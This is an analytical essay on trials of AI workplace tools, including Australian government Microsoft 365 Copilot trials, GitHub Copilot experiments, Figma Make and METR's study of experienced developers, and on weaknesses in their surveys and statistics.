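| During the trial | 3–17 May: 1,159 replies (15–20%) | Five fortnightly surveys: 61 to 131 replies (26–56%) |
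| Last | 2–12 July: 831 replies (11–14%) | 23 August–6 September: 136 replies (59%) |
| Answered both first and last | 330 people | 100 people |

The Treasury's appendix gives a higher figure for its last survey, 164 replies or 71%. Both organisations call their first survey "pre-use" or "pre-trial", but the Treasury ran its survey during the first two weeks of its trial, and some agencies could already have had licences for two months when the wider survey opened.

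Both evaluators acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, and they list other weaknesses. In *Appendix B*, the Digital Transformation Agency notes that participants volunteered or were chosen by their agencies, that 73% were already optimistic about Copilot, and that service-delivery staff made up about 5% of respondents but 25% of the workforce. Agencies started at different times and used different versions of Copilot, since Microsoft released 60 updates during the trial. Staff also grew tired of surveys. The Treasury adds that it had no comparison group, that its trial began in the week after the budget, when workloads may have been unusual, and that people who disliked Copilot probably stopped answering.

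### How often people used it

In the wider trial's last survey, 6% of respondents said they had used Copilot most of the day, 26% a few times a day, 46% a few times a week, 21% a few times a month and 1% not at all. About a third therefore used it daily. At the Treasury, 22% used it at least four or five times a week, including 10% who used it more than once a day.

A six-month trial can therefore give people little practice. Someone who opened Copilot three times a month would have used it 18 times by the end, or fewer if their licence arrived in April. A Treasury employee who used it two or three times a week would have used it 28 to 42 times.

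Use also varied greatly between applications. The table combines the July answers about features with the May answers about expectations, both from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Summary of evaluation findings*.

| Application | Most-used feature | Had used that feature | Copilot met expectations | Neutral | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | Meeting summaries | 72% | 72% | 21% | 7% |
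| Word | Summaries and rewriting | 71% | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| Outlook | Drafting | 43% | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| PowerPoint | Creating content | 33% | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Excel | Data analysis | 20% | 16% | 55% | 28% |

The share of people satisfied with Copilot in each application is almost the same as the share who used its main feature there. Many of the neutral answers probably came from people who hadn't used Copilot in that application and so had nothing to judge. The 55% who were neutral about Copilot in Excel therefore shouldn't count as either lukewarm reviewers or contented users.

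The Treasury's fortnightly surveys suggest that use fell over time. The share of respondents who used Copilot less than once a week or never rose from 24% in the second survey to 29%, 38% and finally 40%, while the share of frequent users stayed between 26% and 31%. It looks like the novelty wore off for most people, while a small group of enthusiasts kept using it.

But the number of replies also fell, from 131 to 68 on the published totals. The number of people reporting little or no use hardly changed, from about 31 (24%) to about 27 (40%), while the number reporting regular use fell from about 100 to about 41. Some regular users may have cut back, but others may just have stopped filling in surveys. If disappointed users were more likely to drop out, as the Treasury suspects, the real decline was steeper than the surveys show.

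### Expectations before, ratings after

In the first survey of Treasury staff, 85% expected Copilot to speed up their work. Afterwards, only 49% agreed that it had, and 22% disagreed. Nobody started with a negative view of using it at the Treasury, but 21% finished with one. In the last survey, 59% said Copilot had helped them do "little to none" of their weekly workload more effectively. But the Treasury defined that answer as 0 to 25%, so it could include someone who got help with a fifth of their workload, which would be a substantial benefit.

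The wider trial found much less disappointment. Of the 330 people who answered both surveys, 75% expected Copilot to speed up their work, and 74% later agreed that it had. Overall optimism rose slightly, from 76% to 79%, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. The clearest drops were in hopes of spending less time on email (43% to 30%) and attending fewer meetings (25% to 12%).

Part of the gap between the two trials may come from the surveys. The wider trial counted "somewhat agree" as agreement, while the Treasury's scale had no such option, so a mildly pleased Treasury employee might have chosen the neutral answer. In the wider trial, people who had already had Copilot for several weeks when they took the first survey may have lowered their expectations by then. The Treasury surveyed its staff earlier, so it may have recorded more of that fall.

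These mixed results produced very different headlines. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* led with the low use, while *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, by the Microsoft executive Puthucode, described the gains as significant.

The Treasury blames the disappointment partly on how it recruited people. Its recruitment page told staff that Copilot used the same technology as ChatGPT and might make them more productive. Of respondents to the first survey, 79% had at least a little experience of generative AI in their personal lives. Staff then got a version of Copilot that had little or no internet access and worked poorly with PDFs and on tasks spread across several applications. Some found that it invented content or attributed statements to the wrong people, and that checking its output took longer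 than doing the task themselves.

Training was also limited. The Treasury provided an onboarding session and a basic online module, and 42 volunteer "champions" were supposed to help their colleagues. Many of the champions did little, and the only consistently active source of support was a group chat. Throughout the trial, participants asked for training tailored to their jobs. One said that working out how Copilot could save them time left them no time to do the work.

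### Eighty minutes a day on slides

The wider trial's last survey asked how many hours a day Copilot saved on each of nine activities. In *Productivity*, the Digital Transformation Agency reports an average saving of 0.59 hours (35 minutes) a day on preparing slides. That average comes from 605 people, but only 33% of respondents, or roughly 270 people, had used Copilot to create content in PowerPoint.

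If the other 335 saved nothing, the 270 users must have saved far more than the average:

- total saving: 605 × 0.59 = 357 hours a day
- saving per user: 357 ÷ 270 = 1.3 hours, or about 80 minutes a day

Few civil servants spend 80 minutes a day making slides, let alone save that much. Some people may have used other features, such as design suggestions, or drafted their slides in Word. But even if none of the 29% who used design suggestions were among the 33%, the saving would still be about 40 minutes per user per day. It seems more likely that many respondents reported the time they saved per presentation, rather than on an average day.

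The answer options made this worse. According to the agency's *Survey questions*, respondents could choose "Copilot has added time", 0, 0.5–1 hour, 1–2 hours and so on up to more than four. Someone who saved ten minutes a day had to choose between nothing and at least half an hour, which the agency would count as 45 minutes when it calculated averages. The option for added time was an improvement on the British survey that produced the figure of 26 minutes a day. For slides, 7% chose it, the highest share for any activity, but the agency didn't explain in its note on the calculation how it counted those answers.

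The estimates are far too high when added up across activities. Multiplying each average by the number of people it is based on, then dividing by the roughly 800 respondents, gives a saving of about five hours per person per day. Yet two-thirds of respondents used Copilot a few times a week or less. The agency warns that its figures are probably upper bounds because they assume people do each task every day. Since most respondents used Copilot so rarely, that assumption accounts for most of the estimated saving.

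### What managers could see

In the wider trial's last survey, about 65% of the 209 managers who responded thought Copilot had improved their team's quality and efficiency, and fewer than 3% thought it had done harm. According to the agency's *Evaluation findings*, however, 61% of managers in the survey two months earlier could not confidently identify Copilot's outputs.

Both results can be true. A manager may notice that briefings arrive sooner without knowing why, or may hear from staff that Copilot helped. But managers who can't tell which briefings involved Copilot can't work out its effect by reading them. Their judgement then depends on what staff tell them, which makes it partly a second-hand self-report.

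These managers were participants themselves. The agency put the question to anyone in its survey who managed staff, so most had volunteered for Copilot and used it. The question was also about "your staff" in general, whether or not those staff had licences.

The Treasury instead surveyed the 124 managers its participants reported to, and 49 (40%) replied. They were much less impressed. 41% saw some improvement in how their staff worked, but 59% saw no effect on efficiency, 65% saw none on quality and 80% saw none on timeliness.

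The Treasury's managers were better witnesses, but they could have missed a real gain, as could the British colleagues who noticed no change. A briefing due on Friday may well arrive on Friday whether it took four hours or six. Managers also had to give one average answer for all the participants they supervised, which could hide a large gain for one person.

Managers would be more useful if they scored real briefings without knowing who had used Copilot, as a researcher did with the fictional tasks at the Department for Business and Trade. Their inability to spot Copilot's work would then help, because their opinion of the tool wouldn't affect the marks.

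### Too little help, or too little practice

There is good evidence that the tool itself was part of the problem. In *Employee-related outcomes*, the Digital Transformation Agency reports that some people gave up after a poor first experience, or because checking and editing took longer than writing from scratch. When users asked for an analysis in Excel, Copilot sometimes only suggested a formula for them to enter, which training would not have fixed. At the Treasury, the share of people who felt at least "fairly competent" with Copilot rose from 30% to 48%, while opinions of it got worse. At least some staff seem to have become disappointed with Copilot as they learned to use it.

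Other evidence suggests that participants lacked practice and support. Many couldn't use Copilot in Outlook because they had an older version of Outlook, and some forgot that Copilot was there. Even at the end of the Treasury's trial, about half the participants felt less than fairly competent. A Microsoft representative had told the Treasury that learning to use Copilot well takes up to 12 weeks, which could have left only two weeks of the 14-week trial for skilled use. People who used Copilot only occasionally would also have had much less practice in 12 weeks than daily users.

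The training figures support this reading less strongly than they seem to. In the wider trial, 38% of people with one form of training felt fairly or very confident, compared with 65% of those with three or more. But the agency counted experimenting with Copilot and looking things up online as forms of training. Keen people do more of both, and people who find a tool helpful have more reason to keep learning about it. Comparing heavy users with light users has the same flaw, because people may use the tool heavily because it helps them.

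A randomised trial of support could separate the two explanations. An agency could give everyone a licence, then give a randomly chosen half tailored training and a few protected hours a week to practise. If that half used Copilot more and finished more work, poor support was holding people back. If their results stayed the same despite the extra practice, the tool was probably the problem.

Copilot may still be worth its licence cost even if people rarely use it. The Treasury estimates that a mid-level employee needs to move only 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover that cost. One participant reported that comparing suppliers' quotes took under an hour with Copilot instead of six or seven. Saving six hours would alone cover the licence for about 28 weeks. But the example was hand-picked and the saving self-reported, and the calculation leaves out training and time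 lost on failed attempts. The Treasury concludes that the benefits probably cover the licence cost, although it did not measure time saved.

The trials are decent evidence that, with the support these agencies gave, most volunteers did not get into the habit of using the Copilot of early 2024 every day. They are poor evidence of what a practised user could have gained, and they don't apply to today's product. The complaint about Excel was that Copilot only suggested steps, and Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) describes a version that carries out edits itself.

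Federal bodies have kept buying Copilot. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* counted about 29,000 paid licences in 2026 across the 67 bodies that had answered a senator's question. That is several times the number in the trial, but a licence count doesn't show how often people use the tool.

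## Trials lasting an afternoon, four days and three weeks

The Australian trials left it unclear whether Copilot was of little use or staff had too little practice with it. A longer trial gives people more practice and a wider range of work, but it is harder to control. In a one-afternoon experiment, researchers can give everybody the same task and time it to the minute. Over three weeks of ordinary work, people do different jobs, take holidays, lose interest in the study and sometimes use the tool they agreed to avoid.

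Most of the trials below tested GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, rather than the office product of the same name. Their results range from a 56% cut in working time to no detectable change.

### An hour or two on one small program

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before the tool became generally available. At the time, Copilot ran on a model called Codex and suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed. Researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT hired 95 programmers through a freelancing site and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, along with a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual.

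All participants wrote the same toy web server in JavaScript. A real web server receives requests over a network and sends back pages or error codes. The toy version only had to read a request as text and return the right reply as text. Twelve automatic tests, which participants could see, checked the program. The clock started when a participant opened a copy of the task and stopped when the program first passed every test.

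Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the follow-up survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. With so few people, the confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%.

People often quote this result as "55% faster", which understates it. A group that needs 71 minutes instead of 161 works 2.26 times as fast and would finish 126% more tasks in the same time. In a much larger set of field experiments, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, three companies gave coding assistants to a random subset of 4,867 developers, and completed tasks rose by 26%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes this as roughly half the earlier gain. In matching units, the gain fell by much more than half, from 126% more tasks to 26% more, or from 56% less time per task to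 21% less.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside one company, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster. According to *Vibe Coding*, every later study of a broader group of programmers has found a smaller gain than the original study.

One likely reason is the choice of task. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), a forum post about the experiment, Erich Grunewald called the result a probable upper bound. His reason was that writing a web server is a common, clearly defined job with many examples online. The public code used to train the assistant probably included many of them.

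The payment scheme may also have widened the gap. Participants earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes, less for each further half-hour, and $20 for anything over 150 minutes. After 150 minutes they had no financial reason to hurry, and the average participant without Copilot took longer than that. The recorded times also included any breaks. The four slowest participants, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes each. But the result still holds when Peng and colleagues exclude those four, so slow finishers can't explain most of it.

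The experiment also measured little besides speed and whether each program passed the tests. Nobody assessed whether the programs were secure or easy for someone else to maintain.

Afterwards, participants estimated how much Copilot had helped. Those who had used it gave an average of 35%, well below the measured 56%. People can therefore underestimate how much AI helps them, although experienced programmers in a later trial overestimated their gain.

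The 35% estimate is less informative than it looks, however. The researchers also showed the control group a one-minute video of Copilot and asked how much it would have helped them. Their average estimate was the same as that of the people who had just used Copilot for an hour.

Nobody in the Copilot group had written the program by hand to compare. If their 35% estimate is read as time saved, a job that took 71 minutes with Copilot would have taken 109 minutes without it, but the control group took 161 minutes. A programmer who had never written such a server had little basis for guessing how long it would take by hand.

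A smaller experiment gives another reason not to generalise from one task. *Generative AI in Real-World Workplaces* (Jaffe, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Microsoft studies, reports on 23 Java developers who did one of two tasks, with or without GitHub Copilot. Copilot cut the time by 36% when developers wrote new code with familiar components, but made no substantial difference when they changed existing code with unfamiliar ones. Each average comes from about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain on the second task.

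### Designers, product managers and three design tasks

In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that turns a written request into a working design for a screen. Their experiment varied both the task and the kind of worker. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

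The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan what a product should do and have less practice at drawing it. Half of each group, chosen at random, used Figma Make after five minutes with a guide, and the rest edited by hand. Everyone tried to make the same three changes to a social media app:

- convert a screen to dark colours
- add a "Help & Support" option to a menu
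- build a panel for comments that appears when the user clicks an icon

A moderator stopped the clock when the design matched a picture of the target. The table gives the estimated effect of having Figma Make. Times are in minutes and seconds, and a minus sign means people with the tool were slower or less likely to finish.

| Task | Time saved, designers | Time saved, product managers | Change in share finishing, designers | Change in share finishing, product managers |
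|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark colours | −1:21 | 3:13 | −7 points | +9 points |
| Menu option | 1:10 | 4:34 | −11 points | +13 points |
| Comment panel | 7:41 | 15:00 | +2 points | +38 points |

Across all three tasks, product managers saved almost 23 minutes, or 35%. Designers saved seven and a half minutes, or 17%, nearly all of it on the comment panel, the hardest task. The designers' saving was only just statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis it fell to three minutes and was no longer significant. When a designer can make a change in a few minutes, writing a request and waiting for the result probably takes about as long as doing the work.

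The headline saving for the whole sample, averaged across tasks, was about 20%, but that number describes neither group well. The trial would have found no saving if it had included only designers and the first two tasks, and a very large saving if it had included only product managers and the comment panel.

The time savings reported for product managers are probably also underestimates. Only 56% of them finished the comment panel, and the estimated 38-point effect implies that roughly 75% finished with Figma Make and 37% without it. Stewart and colleagues could only compare the times of people who finished, so they compared three-quarters of one group with the most capable third or so of the other. Many of the product managers who gave up would presumably have taken much longer.

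Participants' opinions matched the measured times fairly well here. Product managers with Figma Make rated the tasks more than a point easier on a seven-point scale, while designers' ratings barely changed. Participants rated each task right after doing it, so they didn't have to recall weeks of work. They also didn't have to estimate how long the task would have taken by hand.

None of this gives the saving for a job, because the experiment did not cover how often product managers edit designs.

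### Four days at SAP

For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied 22 developers at the software company SAP over four days. The developers did set exercises on the first and last days. In between, they did their normal jobs and kept a log. For each task, they recorded whether they had used AI and whether it had helped, and rated their productivity and mental effort. The exercises used GitHub Copilot, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the default. In their normal work, the developers could use any AI tool.

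They logged 445 tasks, of which about 185 were development work such as coding, debugging and testing. They used AI for 55% of these. Their average productivity rating was 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.275). They rated mental effort higher with AI, at 4.72 against 4.14, and that difference was statistically significant.

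The same developers had been much more positive in general terms. Before the study, they rated their agreement that AI increased their productivity at an average of 4.32 out of 5. During it, they called AI helpful in 88% of the development tasks where they used it. People who think about AI in general may mostly remember the times it did well, whereas people rating one afternoon's debugging also consider the suggestions that didn't help.

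The ratings are weak evidence that AI made no difference, though. The confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 points, so the gain could be as large as the increase in mental effort. The developers also chose when to use AI. If they saved it for the hardest problems, it could have helped them even though the ratings were similar. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think this is less likely, because participants mostly described using AI for routine work.

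The average developer also logged only about nine development tasks, five with AI and four without, so one difficult bug could pull down either average. The researchers estimate that 82% of the variation in ratings was between tasks done by the same person and 18% was between people.

That 82% may apply only to mental effort. The published productivity averages for three categories of work (4.57, 3.30 and 2.25) are almost identical to the mental effort averages (4.57, 3.30 and 2.23). The 4.57 average for development work is also inconsistent with ratings of 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without. Somebody may have copied the wrong numbers.

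At the end of the trial, 16 of the 22 developers said they would change how they used AI. One planned to turn off the suggestions that appear during typing, another to write more detailed instructions, and others to try AI on unit tests or summaries. On average, the developers had already been using generative AI for 6 to 12 months.

Stating a plan takes little effort, and participants may have wanted to tell the researchers that the study had been worthwhile. But if even half of them followed through, the four-day study recorded habits that were about to change. The study probably prompted some of the change, because it made people try Copilot on six kinds of exercise and reflect on every task.

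Developers who used only Copilot's inline suggestions or only its chat window finished the exercises faster than those without Copilot, while those who used both in the same exercise did not. Switching between the two may waste time, or developers may have switched because they were already stuck, in which case advising them to use only one would not help.

### Three weeks in a billion lines of code

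*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot at a large software company in summer 2023. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The company's engineers worked on more than a billion lines of code, some of it 35 years old, which is very different from writing a simple web server from scratch.

The researchers contacted 10,000 randomly chosen engineers. Of these, 337 filled in the first survey, 269 agreed to take part, and 228 of those worked in eligible countries. People who already used Copilot carried on with it. The researchers randomly split the rest into a treatment group, who started using it, and a control group, who agreed to avoid AI coding tools for three weeks. Everyone received a short diary to fill in each day.

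Only 106 of the 228 made it into the final analysis:

- 29 in the control group
- 35 in the treatment group
- 42 who had already been using Copilot

The randomised comparison includes only the 64 people who completed at least one diary and the closing survey and followed their instructions.

Losing more than half the participants is worse than starting with a smaller trial, because random assignment had made the groups similar but did not determine who stayed. The researchers had balanced the two groups by gender, yet women made up 10 of the 35 people left in the treatment group and 3 of the 29 in the control group. The groups could also have come to differ in less visible ways, such as workload or patience with new software.

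About a quarter of the treatment group never used AI tools, and about a quarter of the control group tried them, despite their instructions. Excluding these people removes the least interested from the treatment group and the most interested from the control group, so any remaining difference between the groups is partly due to enthusiasm.

Keeping everyone in their original group avoids that bias but shrinks the measured effect. If 75% of one group and 25% of the other use the tool, the gap in use is only 50 percentage points. A tool that truly saves 20% of working time would then appear to save about 10%. (The shrinkage would be smaller if most of the control group's rule-breakers only tried AI once or twice.)

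### Opinions rose while the records stayed flat

After three weeks, the treatment group's average agreement that AI coding tools were useful had risen from 2.93 to 3.51 on a five-point scale, and their agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" had risen from 2.72 to 3.61. Both changes were statistically significant. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

These answers moved from slightly below neutral to about halfway between neutral and agreement, so the engineers became mildly positive. Butler and colleagues also tested the changes within the treatment group without subtracting the change in the control group, which risks crediting Copilot with changes that also occurred without it. In the same survey, agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 in the treatment group, but it also rose from 4.23 to 4.46 among people who had not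 been given Copilot.

The researchers sorted 99 written comments about changes in how participants worked into 129 separate points, of which 84% were positive. This was the most quotable result, but it was misstated as 84% of participants reporting positive changes. An engineer who mentioned three benefits counted three times. The other 16% of points included "no change" as well as complaints, such as one engineer's that Copilot "slows me down and gets in the way".

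The company's telemetry showed no sign of a change. For each measure, the researchers calculated how much each group changed from the six weeks before the trial to the three weeks during it, then compared those changes. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed between the groups, provided they would have changed by the same amount without the trial.

| Measure | Difference in change | p-value | Stated power |
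|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | −89.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Pull requests | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hours a pull request stayed open | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minutes in development software | −21.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Minutes on email | −7.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Minutes building software | −52.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

None of the six differences is close to statistical significance. The power figures in the last column can't be interpreted, because Butler and colleagues don't state the effect size they used. With a stated size, a power of 1.0 would mean that a trial was practically certain to detect an effect that large, so a non-significant result would be very informative.

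Some researchers calculate power for the effect they observed. Power calculated this way follows from the p-value, and p-values of 0.5 to 0.9 correspond to a power of only about 5% to 10%. The power values of 1.0 must therefore refer to much larger assumed effects or be mistakes. Either way, they are no reason to believe that Copilot left pull requests or development time unchanged.

The p-values give a better idea of what the trial could detect. A 21-minute difference in time spent in development software, with a p-value of 0.6, implies a confidence interval from roughly 100 minutes less to 60 minutes more. That is too wide to show that the effect is close to zero. The researchers don't report the period these minutes cover or the usual total, so we can't judge how large these differences are as a share of the work.

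Developers' output varies so much that even very large trials produce imprecise estimates. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports a 26% gain across 4,867 developers, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. A three-week comparison of 64 people was unlikely to detect a gain of that size.

The measures are also weak evidence about productivity. People could spend less time in development software because they finished sooner or because they were in meetings, and fewer code changes could mean tidier code.

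### Too few coding days

Butler and colleagues suggest that the telemetry might have missed a real effect because some engineers ignored their instructions, three weeks was too short to become proficient, and many people had little chance to code.

The diaries support the last of these. Engineers who had Copilot reported using AI tools in 56% of their entries, which would be about 8 of the 15 working days. On other days they were in meetings, planning, on call, or working in languages that Copilot handled badly. The researchers also cite a study in which developers spent only 21% of their working time writing code. At that rate, three 40-hour weeks include about 25 hours of coding. The freelancers in the web-server experiment said they coded for nine hours a day, so they would get that much practice in under three days.

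The share of the week spent coding also limits how much time a coding assistant can save. If coding takes 21% of the week and Copilot cuts that time by 56%, as in the web-server experiment, the saving is 0.21 × 0.56, or about 12% of the week. If it cuts coding time by 21%, the saving is about 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation caused by holidays, sprint planning and difficult bugs.

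Engineers could have been right that Copilot was useful even though the telemetry showed no effect. Some used it instead of web searches, or to write comments and documentation they disliked writing, which might well make the job more pleasant without producing more pull requests. They could also have been wrong, since people who enjoy a new tool often overestimate its usefulness in the third week, and the trial can't show which explanation is correct.

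### Where the 11 weeks come from

Butler and colleagues cite research to support the idea that three weeks was too short. It suggests that people need to use AI for 11 minutes a day over 11 weeks before they report improved productivity. Microsoft also cited an 11-week figure in connection with the British civil service trial. Anyone whose pilot has disappointing results after a month could easily cite such a figure to argue that the pilot was too short.

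It comes from Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*, an article about a survey of 1,300 users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant. The 11 minutes are the daily time saving, by users' own estimate, at which they began to see value in Copilot. *Dear Diary* wrongly describes them as minutes of use. The 11 weeks are supposedly how long it takes for most people to say that Copilot has improved four aspects of their work. The table shows the share of users who reported each improvement, by how long they had been using Copilot.

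| Reported improvement | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 10 weeks | More than 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Enjoy work more | 45% | 49% | 57% |
| Better work-life balance | 23% | 27% | 34% |
| Attend fewer meetings | 18% | 22% | 37% |

Two-thirds of the newest group already felt more productive, and the share then rose slowly, with no sign of a turning point in productivity at 11 weeks. For work-life balance and meetings, most people reported no improvement even after more than 10 weeks. The 11-week figure seems to come from how the analysts grouped the answers, since their last group started after week 10. If it had started after week 14, the same method would have produced a 15-week rule.

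The survey also didn't follow people as they learned. Jaffe and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 885 responses to the same survey, which compared people who had been using Copilot for different lengths of time. They warn that this kind of data can't establish what caused the differences, and that people who like such tools may be over-represented.

A small number of dropouts could account for the whole rise in reported productivity. Of 100 new users, say 67 feel more productive and 33 don't. If 11 of the 33 give up on Copilot and never answer the survey, the share who feel more productive rises from 67% to 75% (67 of the remaining 89), even though no one has learned anything or changed their mind.

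The people with the most experience were also among Copilot's first users, and their employers may have picked them because they were keen. Everyone surveyed had used Copilot for at least three weeks, so the survey has no data on the first two weeks, when people probably learn fastest.

Even if the survey were reliable, it would not explain the results of *Dear Diary*. Most users in Microsoft's survey with three to six weeks' experience already said they were more productive, so we would expect engineers to report a benefit by the end of a three-week trial. The engineers did become more positive, but the telemetry stayed flat, and the survey contains no telemetry.

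People get better at using these tools, and researchers measured this improvement by recording customer-support agents' work over several months. The right length for a trial depends on the job, the tool and how often people use it.

### Work that never comes up

A short trial also leaves out rare tasks, however quickly people learn. Suppose that a certain kind of task, such as tracing a fault through someone else's code, comes up at random once every 20 working days on average. The chance of not meeting it at all in a trial of *t* working days is:

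chance of never meeting the task = e^(−*t*/20)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. For four days, the exponent is −0.2 and the chance is 82%. The table also gives the chances of meeting the task once and more than once. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Length of trial | Never | Once | More than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 working days | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 15 working days (three weeks) | 47% | 35% | 17% |
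| 60 working days (twelve weeks) | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Nearly half the participants in a three-week trial would therefore have nothing to report about this task. If a job includes ten kinds of task like this one, the average participant would do about two of them in four days, five in three weeks and nearly all of them in twelve weeks.

The formula doesn't apply to tasks with fixed dates, such as annual reports, which even a two-month trial can miss for everybody.

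Someone who does a task once during a trial can judge the tool's effect on it only a little better than someone who never does it. They do the task either with the tool or without it, and have to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Faults also vary enormously in difficulty, so if fixing one takes two hours with Copilot, that may be because Copilot helped or because the fault was easy. A first attempt also includes time spent working out what to ask for, which might not be needed on the second.

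Pooling everyone's attempts at the task still gives an imprecise estimate of the time saved. In a trial the size of *Dear Diary*, 35 people with the tool would do the task about 26 times in total over three weeks, and 29 people without it about 22 times. If the standard deviation of the completion times is half the average, the confidence interval for the saving would extend about 28 percentage points either side of the estimate. The trial would usually fail to detect a true saving of 20%, and most of the attempts with the tool would be first attempts.

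Organisers who can't wait three months could set the rare tasks themselves. They could collect faults that the company has already fixed and give each participant several, with the tool available for a randomly chosen half. The exercise would be somewhat less realistic, because participants would know that nothing depends on it. But in two days everyone could get as much practice at the task as in three months of ordinary work.

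## Experienced programmers who felt faster and were slower

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers took longer on average when they could use AI. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by a fifth.

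The developers were experts on their own projects, with an average of five years' experience and 1,500 contributions. The projects were on average ten years old and 1.1 million lines long. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

### Tasks first, then the coin flip

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and split large ones into pieces of about two hours or less. They then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After both forecasts were made, METR assigned the task to one condition or the other, in most cases with a simulated coin flip.

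On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an assistant that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They mostly ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could search the web but not use generative AI. The coin flips produced 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

Defining the tasks in advance avoids a problem with trials that count output. An assistant can raise the number of pull requests or lines of code just by leading people to split up their work or write wordier code. In this trial, the work was the same whether or not a task was randomly assigned to allow AI, and the outcome was the time it took. Every developer also did tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't, so the result doesn't depend on two groups being equally skilled.

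Strictly speaking, the trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned.

Becker and colleagues define the effect as a ratio of expected times, minus one:

effect = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

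A result of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI allowed, and +100% that they took twice as long.

Luck gave the AI group slightly harder tasks. Without AI, developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average, against 106 for the others. The raw average times differed by 34%, which therefore overstates the effect. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts (116 ÷ 106, or 1.09) brings the difference down to about 22%. Becker and colleagues make the adjustment more precisely with a regression:

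log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

*AI* is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, so β is the average gap in log time between the two kinds of task when their forecasts are equal. Logarithms make the model compare times in percentages, so a 10% overrun counts equally on short and long tasks. The researchers convert β to a percentage effect by calculating e^β − 1. Here β is about 0.17, which gives 19%.

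This works even if the forecasts are inaccurate, provided they give some indication of which tasks will take longer. Developers made them before the coin flip, so if they habitually underestimate how long tasks take, that affects both groups alike.

### What people expected, remembered and logged

METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The table lists all the figures and applies each to a task that would take two hours without AI.

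| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 143 minutes (122 to 167) |

Taking 19% longer means finishing about 16% less work per hour, because 1 ÷ 1.19 is 0.84. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), a detailed commentary by a pre-publication reviewer of the paper, slightly overstates the slowdown by calling it a 19% fall in productivity.

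The lower end of the interval is only 2%, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all is moderate. Another method, which accounts for chance in which 16 developers took part, gives a somewhat wider interval that could well include zero.

The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is much stronger. Their estimate of −20% is 22 percentage points below the bottom of the interval, so even a somewhat wider interval would not include it. Even if AI actually had no effect on their speed, they believed it had saved them a fifth of their time.

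These figures, including the 19% slowdown, apply to the tools of early 2025 and do not estimate AI's effect on programmers today. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March of that year, using models that are now far out of date. METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but its follow-up trial could not reliably show by how much.

### The measured times were self-reports too

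The main measured times in the trial came from the developers, who reported them task by task, although many accounts contrast what developers said with clock readings. Developers entered the time they had spent before submitting the code for review, and then any time spent on changes the reviewer requested. They counted only active work, so if a review took three days to arrive and led to 20 minutes of changes, they entered 20 minutes.

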